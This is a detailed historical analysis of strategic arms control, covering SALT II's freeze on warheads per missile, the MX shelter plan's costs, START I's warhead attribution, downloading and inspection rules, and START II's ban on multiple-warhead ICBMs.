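An ICBM counted as new if it differed from every ICBM tested before the cut-off in the number of stages or the kind of propellant in any stage, or by more than 5 per cent in length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight. A government had reason to call a missile new if it wanted to put more RVs on it, since the number on old types was frozen, and to call it old if it had already used up its single new type. The negotiators made an exception for missiles that became lighter because they carried fewer RVs or decoys, so a side could remove warheads without using up its one new type.

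Because the bus manoeuvres before it releases each RV, a test could rehearse the release of more RVs than the missile carried. If a missile flew with ten RVs but its bus made 14 release manoeuvres, engineers would learn much of what they needed to know to build a missile with 14 warheads, while a radar would still count only ten. American negotiators had reason to worry about this. In March 1979, as Soule and Davison note, newspapers reported that the Soviet Union had tested a version of the SS-18 able to deliver more than ten warheads, and whether it could continue such tests depended on the wording of the treaty. The final wording prohibited them by requiring that, after 1 May 1979, the number of release manoeuvres in a test not exceed the missile's RV limit, whether or not the bus released anything.

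Missiles also release decoys, and these releases did not count if the manoeuvres differed from those used for RVs. This left some room for argument, since an analyst would have to judge from radar tracks and intercepted signals how the bus had manoeuvred.

Other rules set minimum weights for RVs. Each RV on an existing MIRVed ICBM had to weigh at least as much as the lightest one that type had carried before the cut-off. Fractionation requires small warheads, and a country that could test light RVs ten at a time would have them ready to deploy in larger numbers when the treaty ended. Missiles with a single RV needed a rule too, because a big missile with one small warhead has room for more. If such a missile had a device for aiming its RV after the boosters burned out, the RV had to make up at least half of the throw-weight, so a second RV of that weight would leave none for the bus. If the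 missile had no such device, its RV had to weigh at least as much as the lightest one on that country's MIRVed ICBMs.

Finally, if a type of missile had ever been flown with two or more independently targetable RVs, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed. The Soviet Union had versions of its newer ICBMs with one large warhead, which satellites could not distinguish from the MIRVed versions once they were in their silos. Under this rule, they all counted toward the ceilings on MIRVed missiles. Launchers were treated similarly. All the ICBM silos around Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, in Ukraine, counted as MIRVed, although some held older single-warhead missiles. START I later extended the idea by assigning all missiles of a type the same agreed number of warheads.

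Each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or to use deliberate concealment against them. This promise was hard to apply to telemetry, the measurements that a test missile radios to its engineers. Either side could encrypt its telemetry except where doing so impeded verification, and the two governments never agreed on when it did. A radar can count RVs as they separate, but estimating each one's weight is much harder without telemetry. The limit on the number of RVs was therefore easier to check than the rules on weight that supported it.

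### Launchers multiplied by warheads

The numerical limits in SALT II applied to launchers, not warheads. Each side could have 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers in all, falling to 2,250 in 1981. Within that total, the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, the copy kept by the American Presidency Project, has three lower ceilings:

- **1,320** for MIRVed missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles together
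- **1,200** for MIRVed missiles alone
- **820** for MIRVed ICBMs

The Federation of American Scientists' website misprints the treaty's 1,320 ceiling as "1,320,455".

A ceiling on launchers puts no limit on warheads unless each launcher also has a maximum. SALT I had lacked one, which is partly why the Soviet Union could multiply its warheads without adding a single silo. Under SALT II the product had an upper bound. The Soviet Union had 308 SS-18s and could not build more silos for them or convert smaller silos to take them, so its existing missile types could carry at most

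308 × 10 + 512 × 6 = 6,152 warheads

within the ceiling of 820. The existing American Minuteman IIIs came to 550 × 3 = 1,650. If the Soviet Union used its one new type to replace the SS-17 and SS-19 with a ten-warhead missile, it could reach 820 × 10 = 8,200, which was the true maximum for MIRVed ICBMs.

The warhead limit for submarine missiles was too high to matter much. The United States had 550 MIRVed ICBMs, so the ceiling of 1,200 MIRVed missiles left room for 650 on submarines. At 14 warheads each, those could have carried 9,100 warheads, far more than the United States ever deployed on submarine missiles. The negotiators had focused on ICBMs, which in 1979 were the only missiles accurate enough to threaten silos.

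### How many warheads an SS-18 could have carried

Supporters of the treaty often claimed that an SS-18 could carry 20 or 30 warheads if nothing prevented it. Published estimates roughly support this. Soule and Davison thought that a rocket of its size could in theory carry about 25 warheads of 200 kilotons, like those on Minuteman III, instead of ten with several times that yield. Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, alluded to a range of 20 to 40. The smaller SS-17 and SS-19 might have carried 14 each. On these figures, without a limit per missile, 820 launchers (308 for SS-18s and 512 for the smaller missiles) could have carried 308 × 25 + 512 × 14 warheads, or about 15,000.

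These numbers describe what the boosters could lift. No such missile existed, and the Soviet Union would have had to design a new warhead, produce it by the thousand and test the result extensively. Accuracy also tends to fall as a bus releases its warheads one after another, and smaller warheads have to land closer to their targets. Soule and Davison assumed that Soviet missiles of the 1990s would land within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of their targets, which would give a 200-kiloton warhead a better than 90 per cent chance of destroying a concrete shelter. According to the Soviet records that Podvig studied, the best missile deployed in 1988 had an accuracy of 220 metres. Under the formula for a single warhead, a 90 per cent chance of destroying the shelter at 150 metres falls to about 67 per cent at 220 metres.

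The poorer accuracy would also have made larger warheads less effective, though to a lesser degree. The 98 per cent chance that Soule and Davison gave them would have fallen to about 85 per cent. So 15,000 small warheads would still have threatened roughly twice as many shelters as the 6,000 or so large ones that the Soviet Union was expected to have. The estimate of 25 per missile was speculative, but the danger would have remained even if the estimate was off by a fair amount.

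### What the freeze was worth to the MX shelter plan

The freeze mattered most to a plan for hiding American missiles. According to DSIAC's *The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM*, a history from a Defense Department information centre, Carter planned to move 200 MX missiles at random among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah, spaced about a mile apart. An attacker who could not tell which shelters were occupied would have to target all of them, using 23 warheads for each missile. Soule and Davison assumed that 85 per cent of Soviet missiles would work and that 98 per cent of the warheads on those would destroy their target shelters. The attacker would then destroy about 0.36 warheads for every one it used, even though each MX carried ten. If the same missile were in a silo, the attacker would destroy well over four warheads for every one it used.

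Against this system, the Soviet Union would have gained a great deal from more warheads but very little from better accuracy, since almost every warhead that arrived would already destroy its shelter. The United States would have exchanged a problem it could not control, Soviet accuracy, for one that a treaty might control, the number of Soviet warheads.

Soule and Davison calculated how large a shelter system would have to be for 1,000 American warheads to survive. In their base case, the Soviet Union keeps to 820 MIRVed ICBMs and adds no warheads to them, so it has 5,928 warheads. This is less than 6,152 because some of the missiles are SS-17s, which carry only four each. The United States builds 5,500 shelters and 310 MX missiles, and dismantles one Minuteman silo for each MX. If the Soviet Union uses two warheads on each of the 744 remaining ICBM silos, it has about 4,440 left for the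 shelters. Those destroy about 3,700 shelters, so about a third of the shelters survive, and with them about 100 MX missiles.

The table shows how the requirement changes with the Soviet force. Costs are in billions of 1980 dollars and include 12.5 years of operation.

| Soviet MIRVed ICBMs | Soviet warheads | Shelters | MX missiles | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 550, existing loads | 3,900 | 3,200 | 250 | 26.6 |
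| 820, existing loads | 5,928 | 5,500 | 310 | 34.7 |
| 820, with a new ten-warhead type | 8,200 | 7,700 | 360 | 41.2 |
| 820, no limit per missile | 15,000 | 13,800 | 420 | 47.8 |
| 1,400, existing loads | 9,100 | 8,900 | 380 | 44.6 |
| 1,400, no limit per missile | 23,000 | 21,000 | 520 | 62.5 |

Soule and Davison estimate that losing the limit per missile would have cost $13 billion more than their base case, which assumes that the Soviet Union would otherwise have kept the same number of warheads on each missile. If the comparison is instead with the 8,200 warheads that SALT II permitted, the freeze saved 6,100 shelters and $6.6 billion. The cost rises more slowly than the number of shelters because smaller warheads would have let the United States build the extra shelters 4,000 feet apart instead of 7,000, at $1.8 million each instead of $2.6 million.

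The table also shows how far the two kinds of limit depended on each other. Removing the limit on warheads per missile adds $13.1 billion to the base case, and removing the limit on launchers adds $9.9 billion. Removing both adds $27.8 billion, nearly $5 billion more than the sum of the two separate increases, because each extra missile would also carry extra warheads.

Carter's plan was smaller than any system in the table except the one for 550 Soviet missiles. On the same assumptions, about 47 of its 200 missiles would survive an attack by the base-case force, and perhaps 23 would survive an attack by 8,200 warheads. Without a limit on warheads per missile, the attacker could have aimed almost three warheads at every shelter. There was also little point in building only part of such a system. Soule and Davison calculated that the first 2,500 shelters would protect only about 150 warheads,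 because many warheads survive only when there are more shelters than the attacker can destroy.

SALT II was to expire at the end of 1985, before the freeze could protect any shelters. The first shelters would not have been ready until early 1986, and the last until 1990 or 1991, so the United States would have needed an extension. *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options*, a chapter of *MX Missile Basing* (1981) by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, warned that Soviet negotiators could demand concessions on other weapons in return for agreeing to a warhead limit. It also predicted that the shelters would give the Soviet Union a strong incentive to add warheads. The United States could not stop building shelters until they outnumbered Soviet warheads, and Soviet planners would hesitate to stop adding warheads while the building continued.

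Missiles in storage were also a problem, because SALT II did not limit how many missiles of most types a country could manufacture. It did ban systems for rapidly reloading silos and the storage of spare missiles beside them. Soule and Davison estimated that if the Soviet Union had found a way to launch spares carrying another 4,500 warheads, the United States would have needed 11,000 shelters instead of 5,500, at an extra cost of up to $14 billion.

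Missile defence was the obvious fallback if the Soviet threat grew beyond the limits of SALT II. GAO's *Potential of LoAD Ballistic Missile Defense System for Protecting the MX Missile* (1980), a report by the auditors of Congress, examined a system of small radars and nuclear-armed interceptors, with one unit for each MX. The system appeared economical, provided that engineers could make it work, but the ABM Treaty of 1972 prohibited its deployment. Losing the limit on warheads would therefore have put pressure on the limit on defences, and similar Soviet defences would then have led American planners to want more warheads.

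The two governments also disagreed about whether SALT II allowed the shelters. The treaty banned additional fixed ICBM launchers, and Soviet officials regarded a shelter as one. American officials replied that a shelter could not fire a missile without the launching equipment that travelled with it. Ronald Reagan had attacked the scheme in his election campaign, apparently over its cost, its complexity and its effects on local people and land. By September 1981 the leading option was 100 missiles in 1,000 shelters. In *Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability*, a Congressional Research Service report, Medalia (1981) expected this system to offer negligible protection without an elaborate missile defence. Reagan abandoned the shelters that October, so the two governments never had to settle their disagreement.

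### Whether the freeze locked in a Soviet advantage

American critics complained that the freeze turned a temporary Soviet lead into a legal entitlement. With existing missiles, the Soviet Union could have 6,152 warheads on MIRVed ICBMs and the United States 1,650, a ratio of nearly four to one. Only the Soviet Union had modern heavy ICBMs, and the treaty prevented the United States from building any, since the one new ICBM type it was allowed had to be light. Paul Nitze, a former SALT negotiator who became the treaty's best-known opponent, thought the gap in throw-weight mattered more than any count of launchers. The limit of ten warheads per SS-18 also left the Soviet Union with enough for the attack Americans feared, a strike on their missile silos. Two warheads for each of the 1,054 silos came to 2,108, and the SS-18s alone carried 3,080.

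The critics were right that SALT II left the Minuteman silos as exposed as before, because a limit that only stops a number from rising does not reduce an existing threat. Carter had sought stricter limits in March 1977, when he proposed a ceiling of 550 MIRVed ICBMs, with no more than 150 missiles of the SS-18 class, but Brezhnev rejected the proposal. If the Soviet Union had accepted it and kept its existing number of warheads on each type of missile, it would have had about 3,900 warheads on its MIRVed ICBMs.

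The complaint about unequal numbers is less convincing. The ceilings were the same for both sides, and the United States had 550 MIRVed ICBMs because it preferred to keep most of its missile warheads at sea, where they were safer. It also remained free to deploy the MX with ten warheads. Above all, the Soviet Union had the most to gain from an end to the freeze, because its missiles were larger. The MX could have carried a few more warheads than the treaty allowed, while an SS-18 might have carried 15 more. Critics who considered throw-weight the true measure of Soviet strength therefore had a particular reason to value a rule that kept the Soviet Union from converting that throw-weight into warheads.

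Other opponents doubted that the Soviet Union would keep its word or that the United States could tell if it didn't. In October 1980, after the secretary of state had called the coming election a national referendum on arms control, the Republican congressman Robin Beard released information on recent Soviet military activities. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* (1980) reported the release as a warning about loopholes and grey areas as well as the Soviet build-up. The concern about monitoring had some basis, because the United States had used listening posts in Iran to follow Soviet test launches and had lost them in the revolution of early 1979.

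### Observance without ratification

The Senate never voted on SALT II. Its Foreign Relations Committee endorsed the treaty by nine votes to six in November 1979, but Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan at the end of December, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to postpone the debate. The Soviet government announced that it would not ratify the treaty until the United States had decided whether to do so.

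Both governments still kept broadly to the limits. Reagan had called the treaty "fatally flawed", and in 1981 his administration declared that it did not consider itself bound while it reviewed the text. *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options* nevertheless found that the United States was observing the limits. In May 1982 Reagan promised not to undercut existing agreements as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. Three years later he decided to retire a Poseidon submarine so that a new Trident submarine would not take the United States over the ceiling of 1,200.

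The treaty's expiry date, 31 December 1985, passed without an immediate change. In May 1986 Reagan announced that he would no longer base decisions about American forces on SALT limits, citing Soviet violations. On 28 November the air force brought its 131st bomber equipped with cruise missiles into service, exceeding the treaty's limit of 1,320 launchers. The United States kept the Minuteman III at three warheads and, from the end of that year, deployed the MX with ten.

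Reagan's reports to Congress from 1984 onwards accused the Soviet Union of encrypting telemetry that the United States needed for verification and of developing a second new ICBM, the SS-25, after it had declared the ten-warhead SS-24 as its one permitted type. They did not accuse it of testing an ICBM with more RVs than the frozen number. The disputed rule closest to the RV limit governed the weight of single RVs. The Soviet government said the SS-25 was only a modernised version of the older SS-13. American officials replied that its single RV would then break the rule for existing types, because it weighed less than half of the throw-weight. Soviet officials disputed the American figures, and encryption made the disagreement harder to settle.

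The warhead counts remained in use after the treaty ended. Hobson, writing around 1990, still counted four warheads on the SS-17, six on the SS-19 and ten on the SS-18, with ten on the new SS-24. This is good evidence that the Soviet Union did not build the 25-warhead missile of the 1979 estimates, which would have needed a long and visible series of tests. It is weaker evidence of how many warheads any particular missile carried in its silo, because no American inspector had yet looked under a missile's nose cone.

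## Taking warheads off missiles: the counting and removal rules of START I and START II

George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed START I in July 1991. It took effect in December 1994, after Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had taken over the Soviet Union's obligations. SALT II had limited launchers, but START I also put a ceiling on warheads. Each side could have 6,000, with at most 4,900 on ballistic missiles and at most 1,540 on heavy ICBMs, in practice the SS-18. A government could meet these limits by scrapping missiles or, within limits, by keeping the missiles and removing some of their warheads. The treaty also gave each side's inspectors the right to look under the nose cones of the other side's missiles.

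### Counting by type

Inspectors could not have examined every missile, especially those at sea. The negotiators therefore used a method called attribution, which assigned each type of missile a number of warheads and counted every missile of that type at that number, whatever it carried. Each side could count the other's silos and submarine tubes by satellite, then multiply by the assigned numbers to get the warhead total. A missile that carried fewer warheads than its type's number was still counted at the full number.

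According to the treaty text in the State Department's *START Treaty*, each missile of a type that already existed in 1991 counted as carrying the number of warheads the two governments had listed for that type in a memorandum of data. The table gives these numbers for the main missiles, derived from force estimates in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *START II Treaty* (1995), which recommended approving that treaty.

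| American missile | Warheads counted | Soviet or Russian missile | Warheads counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman II (silo) | 1 | SS-17 (silo) | 4 |
| Minuteman III (silo) | 3 | SS-18 (silo) | 10 |
| MX (silo) | 10 | SS-19 (silo) | 6 |
| Poseidon (submarine) | 10 | SS-24 (silo or train) | 10 |
| Trident I (submarine) | 8 | SS-25 (road-mobile) | 1 |
| Trident II (submarine) | 8 | SS-N-18 (submarine) | 3 |
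| | | SS-N-20 (submarine) | 10 |
| | | SS-N-23 (submarine) | 4 |

Some of these numbers, including those for Minuteman III and Poseidon, are well below what the missiles had carried in tests. For existing types, the negotiators chose a number close to what each type normally carried, and the treaty then banned both sides from testing or deploying a missile with more.

For new types, START I kept SALT II's flight-test rule, which counted a missile at the largest number of RVs it had carried in a test, including empty release manoeuvres. A second rule set a minimum count for large missiles tested with few warheads. It applied to new types with a single RV, or with several RVs on a front section of an existing design. The minimum was 40 per cent of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of its lightest RV, rounded down. Suppose a new missile with a throw-weight of 4,000 kilograms flew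 with three 300-kilogram RVs on a front section of an existing design. Forty per cent of the throw-weight is 1,600 kilograms, enough for 5.3 such RVs, so the missile would count as five. Without this rule, a government could have tested the missile with three RVs, counted it at three and kept the spare capacity for later.

Above all this stood an absolute ceiling. Neither side could produce, test or deploy any ICBM or SLBM with more than ten RVs.

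A "warhead" in START I was thus an accounting unit, as the White House's *START II Article-by-Article Analysis* (1993) points out, and the treaty counted fewer weapons on bombers than they could carry. The Senate committee's report estimates that the United States would have 9,404 weapons under START I, although the limit was 6,000. Missiles accounted for 4,900 of them, and bombers for the other 4,504. The 94 B-52s could carry 20 cruise missiles each but counted as ten, and the 116 B-1 and B-2 bombers counted as one each. The bomber weapons therefore counted as only 1,056, which brought the treaty total to 5,956. Negotiators had less reason to be strict with bombers, which take hours to reach their targets and are poor weapons for a surprise attack on silos.

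### Removing warheads under START I

Removal, or downloading, meant lowering the number of warheads a missile was counted as carrying. START I allowed each side to remove up to 1,250 warheads at any one time, and only from existing types of missile.

The United States could use this allowance on Minuteman III and two other missile types, and the Soviet Union could use it on the SS-N-18 and two others. The SS-N-18 was designed for up to seven RVs, but the treaty counted it at three, so each one in service used four warheads of the allowance. The 208 that Russia still had in December 1994 used 832, which left 418 for its other two types. On its other two types, each side could remove at most 500 warheads in total and at most four per missile.

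Further rules made removal harder to reverse or to fake:

- If a side removed more than two warheads from a missile, it had to destroy the platform that held the RVs and fit a new one. For Minuteman III this applied to any removal at all.
- ICBMs of one type could not count at different numbers at the same base, and the same went for SLBMs on submarines based on the same ocean. Otherwise an inspector who found three RVs on a missile would have had to take the host's word for which kind of missile it was.
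- Once a side had reduced an ICBM type other than Minuteman III, no new ICBM type of its own could count at more than the reduced number. Submarine missiles had a parallel rule.
- Neither side could raise a missile's number again.

The Soviet Union could not meet START I's limits by removing warheads from its heavy ICBMs, because an SS-18 with one warhead could still have lifted ten. It had to destroy half of its 308 SS-18 launchers instead.

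The platform rule matters because the platform determines how quickly warheads can be put back. An eight-warhead platform carrying four has four empty places, already fitted for warheads. If the owners have destroyed that platform and installed a smaller one, they must build another large one before they can restore the warheads. The negotiators seem to have considered two empty places tolerable and three too many.

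The United States used less than half the allowance under these rights. A State Department fact sheet with data for January 2009, the last year of START I, lists 550 Minuteman IIIs counted at 1,250 warheads. At three each, the total would have been 1,650, so the United States had removed 400 from the count, which is consistent with 200 missiles at one warhead and 350 at three. Its 96 Trident I missiles counted at six each instead of eight, the largest cut possible without new platforms. All 336 Trident IIs still counted at eight. The reductions on the Minuteman IIIs and Trident Is total 592 warheads.

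### What inspectors could see

START I allowed each side up to ten RV inspections a year. After arriving at the base, the inspectors chose a missile, went to the silo and confirmed that it was the one they had chosen. Under the State Department's *Annex 3 to the Inspection Protocol*, the host could then prepare the front section for viewing in the launcher, near it, in a vehicle or at a special site.

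During preparation, the host could cheat by quietly removing an RV. The State Department's *Cable 09STATE95978*, which appears to contain a 2009 draft of rules for START I's successor, describes one safeguard. Inspectors could watch or seal every exit from the site, and no vehicle or container could leave until they had searched it or decided not to.

The host also had a legitimate reason to conceal details of its RVs, because a foreign engineer can learn a good deal from an RV's shape and surface about how fast it falls, how accurately it flies and how visible it is on radar. The 2009 draft let the host cover the RVs and the platform, as long as inspectors could still determine how many RVs there were. Under START I, if the host said an object in the front section was not an RV, the escorts had to demonstrate this to the inspectors' satisfaction.

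A cover that is slightly too large might have room for another RV underneath. In February 2005, more than ten years into the treaty, the two governments were still working out how much of a missile to show each other. That month, American officials demonstrated a measuring device for the Trident II cover at the submarine base at Kings Bay, Georgia. Under the procedure that followed, which Scoop, a New Zealand news site, has reproduced, inspectors first looked at the cover for 15 minutes. The escorts could then use the device to show that the cover sat on the missile exactly as it had in the demonstration.

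Attribution made this compromise easier because an inspector had only to establish that a missile carried no more than the number of warheads attributed to it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* treats this as a weakness, since New START later checked how many warheads a missile actually carried. But the counting rule didn't require that check. A Trident II with five RVs and one with eight were both legal and both counted as eight, so inspectors didn't need to tell them apart.

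Flight tests were the other source of information. Under SALT II the two governments had quarrelled for years over how much telemetry each could encrypt. START I banned encryption, with limited exceptions, and required each side to hand over recordings of its tests and the data needed to interpret them. By 1995, according to the Senate committee, each country had installed playback equipment on the other's territory. The recordings helped analysts detect concealed releases and estimate how much an RV weighed. Without the recordings, the 40 per cent rule would have been almost impossible to enforce.

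### What START II changed

The *START II Treaty* of January 1993, which never entered into force, would have banned ICBMs with more than one warhead and roughly halved the ceiling on warheads. START I's allowance for removing warheads from missiles was too small for cuts of that size. The White House analysis gives the example of keeping 432 Trident missiles on 18 submarines and reducing each missile from eight warheads to four. That alone would have removed 1,728 warheads, exceeding both START I's total limit of 1,250 and its sublimit of 500.

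START II therefore lifted both totals. Each side could still remove warheads from only two existing missile types besides Minuteman III and the SS-N-18, and at most four per missile, but it could do so on as many missiles as it liked. It no longer had to destroy and replace platforms, which made the reductions much cheaper. Each side could also remove five warheads instead of four from up to 105 ICBMs of a single type.

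The two treaties would have applied side by side, so the same missile could have had a different warhead count under each. If the United States took two warheads off a Minuteman III and left the old platform in place, the missile would have counted as one warhead under START II and three under START I. The White House analysis explains why this required a separate ban on putting warheads back. START I forbade raising a missile's warhead count, but a Trident II reduced to four warheads would still have counted as eight under START I, so returning it to eight would not have broken that treaty.

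### Minuteman III, the SS-19 and the SS-24

The next table applies the rules to particular missiles. To survive START II's ban, an ICBM had to get down to one warhead.

| Missile | Original number | Lowest under START I | Lowest under START II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| SS-19 | 6 | 2 | 1, on 105 missiles |
| SS-24 | 10 | 6 | 5, with the exception |
| MX | 10 | 6 | 5, with the exception |
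| SS-18 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Minuteman III was the easy case because both treaties allowed the United States to remove two warheads from each missile, reducing its load from three to one. Under START I, doing this to 500 missiles would have used 1,000 of the 1,250 warhead removals the country was allowed and required 500 new platforms. Under START II, the removals didn't count against that allowance and no new platforms were needed. The United States could claim the reduction only one base at a time, once every missile at the base carried a single warhead.

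Removing four of the SS-19's six RVs left two, one more than START II allowed on an ICBM. Russia had 170 of these missiles and did not want to pay for new single-warhead ICBMs to replace them all. In December 1992, during the last weeks of negotiation, the United States agreed to the exception for 105 of them, partly in return for the destruction of every SS-18. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *START II*, no other Russian ICBM in service qualified for it. The 105 missiles had to stay in silos that had held SS-19s when START I was signed, and Russia had to eliminate or convert the launchers of the other 65.

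Russia could not have kept the SS-24 by removing warheads. Removing four would have left six, and even if Russia had used its exception on this missile, five would have remained. Russia would therefore have lost its newest ten-warhead ICBM, with ten in silos and 36 on trains, and the United States would have lost its 50 MXs for the same reason.

The limit of five looks like a bargain fitted to the SS-19, not a judgement about how much spare capacity was safe. Cut to one warhead each, Russia's 105 SS-19s had room for 525 more. Its 46 SS-24s, with nine empty places each, would have had room for 414. The limit did keep Russia from having the spare capacity of both missiles.

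### How warheads come back

Replacing a destroyed silo takes months of digging and pouring concrete, all visible in satellite images, but a missile with one RV looks the same in those images as a missile with six. Returning warheads to a missile, called uploading, also needs no new test flights, because the missile has already flown with the full load. It does need spare warheads, places to mount them, crews, and time.

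The Senate Foreign Relations Committee noted that neither START I nor START II required anyone to dismantle the warheads taken off missiles. An estimate printed in the committee's report put the American stockpile after START II at about 8,500 warheads, although the treaty would have allowed only 3,500 in service. The reserve included 1,000 W78s, the warhead that most Minuteman IIIs had carried, or two for each of the 500 missiles the United States meant to keep.

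Stored warheads need maintenance because they contain tritium, a radioactive gas with a half-life of 12.3 years. About 5.5 per cent of it decays each year, and technicians have to replenish it. The United States had stopped producing tritium, and the committee expected tritium recovered from retired warheads to last perhaps another 15 years. Building new warheads would have been far slower than maintaining old ones, because assembling one took about 2,000 steps.

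The two treaties differed most in their rules on platforms. START II let Russia keep the six-warhead platform on the SS-19, so the committee called the missile one of the treaty's most obvious opportunities for "break-out", a return to larger numbers of warheads before the other side can respond. The committee expected the United States to take the three-warhead platforms off its Minuteman IIIs, after which putting the warheads back would require a massive refit.

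Putting warheads back on missiles is slow. For an ICBM, a convoy has to bring the warheads to the silo, and a crew has to open the lid, remove the nose cone, mount and connect the RVs, and load new targets into the guidance computer. If one crew could finish a missile every day, it would need 15 weeks for 105 SS-19s, and five crews would need three. Submarines have to come into port first, and the committee expected eight to ten of the 14 American Trident submarines to be at sea at any time, so most of the fleet would have had to wait.

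Inspections offer good protection against secret reloading on any significant scale. To hide 300 extra warheads on its SS-19s, Russia would have had to reload 60 of the 105 missiles. Inspecting one SS-19 at random would have had a 57 per cent chance of finding an overloaded missile, and inspecting two would have had an 82 per cent chance. William Perry, the defence secretary, told the committee that a violation would have to involve many hundreds of warheads to matter militarily. The committee thought a smaller number could matter, but a smaller violation also gives a country less reason to risk being caught. Inspections don't help against a government that has decided to leave the treaty. START II allowed withdrawal on six months' notice, after which a country could have reloaded its missiles as fast as its crews could work.

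Putting warheads back on silo-based missiles in a crisis would also bring back the danger that removing them had reduced. With two attacking warheads per silo and the success rate assumed earlier, an attacker destroys 0.475 warheads for each warhead it uses against an SS-19 carrying one, and 2.85 against an SS-19 carrying six. The other side would have a reason to strike before the crews had finished, or soon after. Reloading a submarine's missiles carries less of this risk once the submarine is back at sea.

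American upload capacity was larger than Russia's because so much of it was at sea. By 1995 the United States planned to have 336 Trident II missiles carrying five warheads each on platforms built for eight. That left room for 1,008 more warheads, nearly twice as many as could be added to the SS-19s. Russian critics of START II noticed this. The Senate committee saw the same spare room as insurance against Russian cheating and cited it as one reason to approve the treaty. It also urged the administration to store any Minuteman III platforms it replaced.

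## START II: the ban on land-based missiles with more than one warhead

START I halved the SS-18 force but let both countries keep ten-warhead missiles in silos. START II would have made them give up every ICBM with more than one warhead by 2003, while allowing several warheads on each submarine-launched missile. Much of the bargaining in 1992 was about what the United States would concede in return for that exemption.

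### From Bush's offer to the signature

George H. W. Bush first proposed abolishing MIRVed ICBMs on 27 September 1991, eight weeks after signing START I. He offered no cut in submarine missiles in exchange. Gorbachev replied a week later with smaller steps, listed in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's chronology. He would stop deploying and modernising the rail-based SS-24, keep the existing trains at their bases, and cut warheads to 5,000 instead of the 6,000 START I allowed. The Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of the year, and Bush took the idea to Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin.

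Bush made a larger offer in his State of the Union address of 28 January 1992 (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1992). If the former Soviet Union eliminated all its land-based multiple-warhead missiles, he would scrap the MX, reduce each Minuteman to one warhead, cut the warheads on submarine missiles by about a third, and convert many bombers mainly to conventional use. The proposed ceiling was 4,700 warheads. Whatever Moscow decided, he would also cancel the small single-warhead ICBM that the Scowcroft commission had recommended nine years earlier. With one warhead on each Minuteman III, the United States would have a single-warhead land-based force without paying for a new missile.

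Yeltsin answered on television the next day. He suggested a much lower ceiling of 2,000 to 2,500 warheads and reportedly wanted to remove multiple warheads from submarine missiles as well as ICBMs. Under START I, the United States expected to have 432 submarine missiles with 3,456 warheads, and Russia 376 missiles with 2,096. Limiting each missile to one warhead would have cut those totals to 432 and 376 warheads. To put 1,750 warheads at sea on single-warhead missiles, the United States would have needed 73 Trident submarines instead of 18.

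Yeltsin accepted a ban on MIRVed ICBMs in principle but considered Bush's terms inequitable, according to the Senate committee's report on the *START II Treaty*. The ban would mainly affect land-based missiles, where Russia was strongest, while the United States would keep its lead in bombers and submarine warheads. The Americans broke the impasse by accepting a ceiling of 1,750 submarine warheads, about half of what they had planned under START I. A one-third cut would have left them about 2,300. The overall ceiling of 3,500 warheads was roughly midway between the two presidents' opening figures.

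Bush and Yeltsin announced the deal in the White House Rose Garden on 16 June, after five months of talks. Bush called the missiles they had agreed to eliminate "the world's most dangerous weapons" (*Remarks With President Boris Yeltsin of Russia Announcing Strategic Arms Reductions*, 1992). Yeltsin said that Russia was abandoning an "ominous parity" that had helped leave half its population in poverty. When a reporter asked why friends needed 7,000 nuclear warheads between them, he replied that the figure was so high only because of the enormous cost of dismantling the rest.

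The June agreement was a page or two of principles, and turning it into a treaty took another six months. In the autumn, Russian negotiators made new proposals that departed from the agreement. In December, the United States let Russia reuse 90 SS-18 silos, in addition to making the exception for 105 SS-19s. Russia agreed to destroy all its SS-18 missiles, whereas START I required it to destroy only launchers. Bush and Yeltsin signed the treaty in Moscow on 3 January 1993, 17 days before Bush left office.

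### The two phases

The table gives the limits in Article I of the treaty, taken from Interkomitet's online copy of the full text, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

| | Phase I | Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Seven years after START I took effect | 1 January 2003 |
| All strategic warheads | 3,800–4,250 | 3,000–3,500 |
| On MIRVed ICBMs | 1,200 | 0 |
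| On heavy ICBMs | 650 | 0 |
| On submarine missiles | 2,160 | 1,700–1,750 |

Each country could choose a number within the range or go below it, so only the upper figures were binding. The limit on heavy ICBMs would have left Russia with 65 SS-18s at the end of Phase I. The negotiators seem to have fitted the submarine ceilings to the American fleet. Eighteen Trident submarines carry 432 missiles, which makes 2,160 warheads at five per missile and 1,728 at four.

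The timetable assumed that START I would take effect soon. START I took effect only in December 1994, so Phase I would have ended in December 2001, leaving 13 months for Phase II. The treaty also moved the final deadline forward to the end of 2000 if the two governments agreed on an aid programme within a year of START II taking effect. Because of START I's delay, Phase II would then have been due a year before Phase I.

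From 2003 neither side was to produce, acquire, flight-test or deploy an ICBM that counted as carrying more than one warhead. Both also had to destroy or convert the launchers, including test and training launchers, with a narrow exception for space launches. A limit of zero is easier to check than a limit of 1,200. Under Phase I, analysts would have had to count all of Russia's MIRVed ICBMs to know whether it was over the limit. Under Phase II, as the Senate committee pointed out, a single SS-24 in any launcher outside a space centre would be a clear violation. The ban on flight tests would strengthen the overall ban over time, since a military gradually loses confidence in a missile it cannot test.

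Because START II exempted submarine missiles from the ban, Russia could still test MIRVs at sea. The committee worried that Russia might develop one missile for both submarines and silos. Russian engineers could then gain experience with a multiple-warhead version that the treaty prohibited on land.

### Destroying the SS-18s and converting their silos

The SS-18 had worried American planners since the 1970s, and START II treated it more strictly than any other missile. The treaty required that every SS-18, including spares, be destroyed or used to launch objects into space. It also banned the transfer of heavy ICBMs to anyone. This ban applied provisionally from the day of signature, when 104 SS-18s were still in Kazakhstan.

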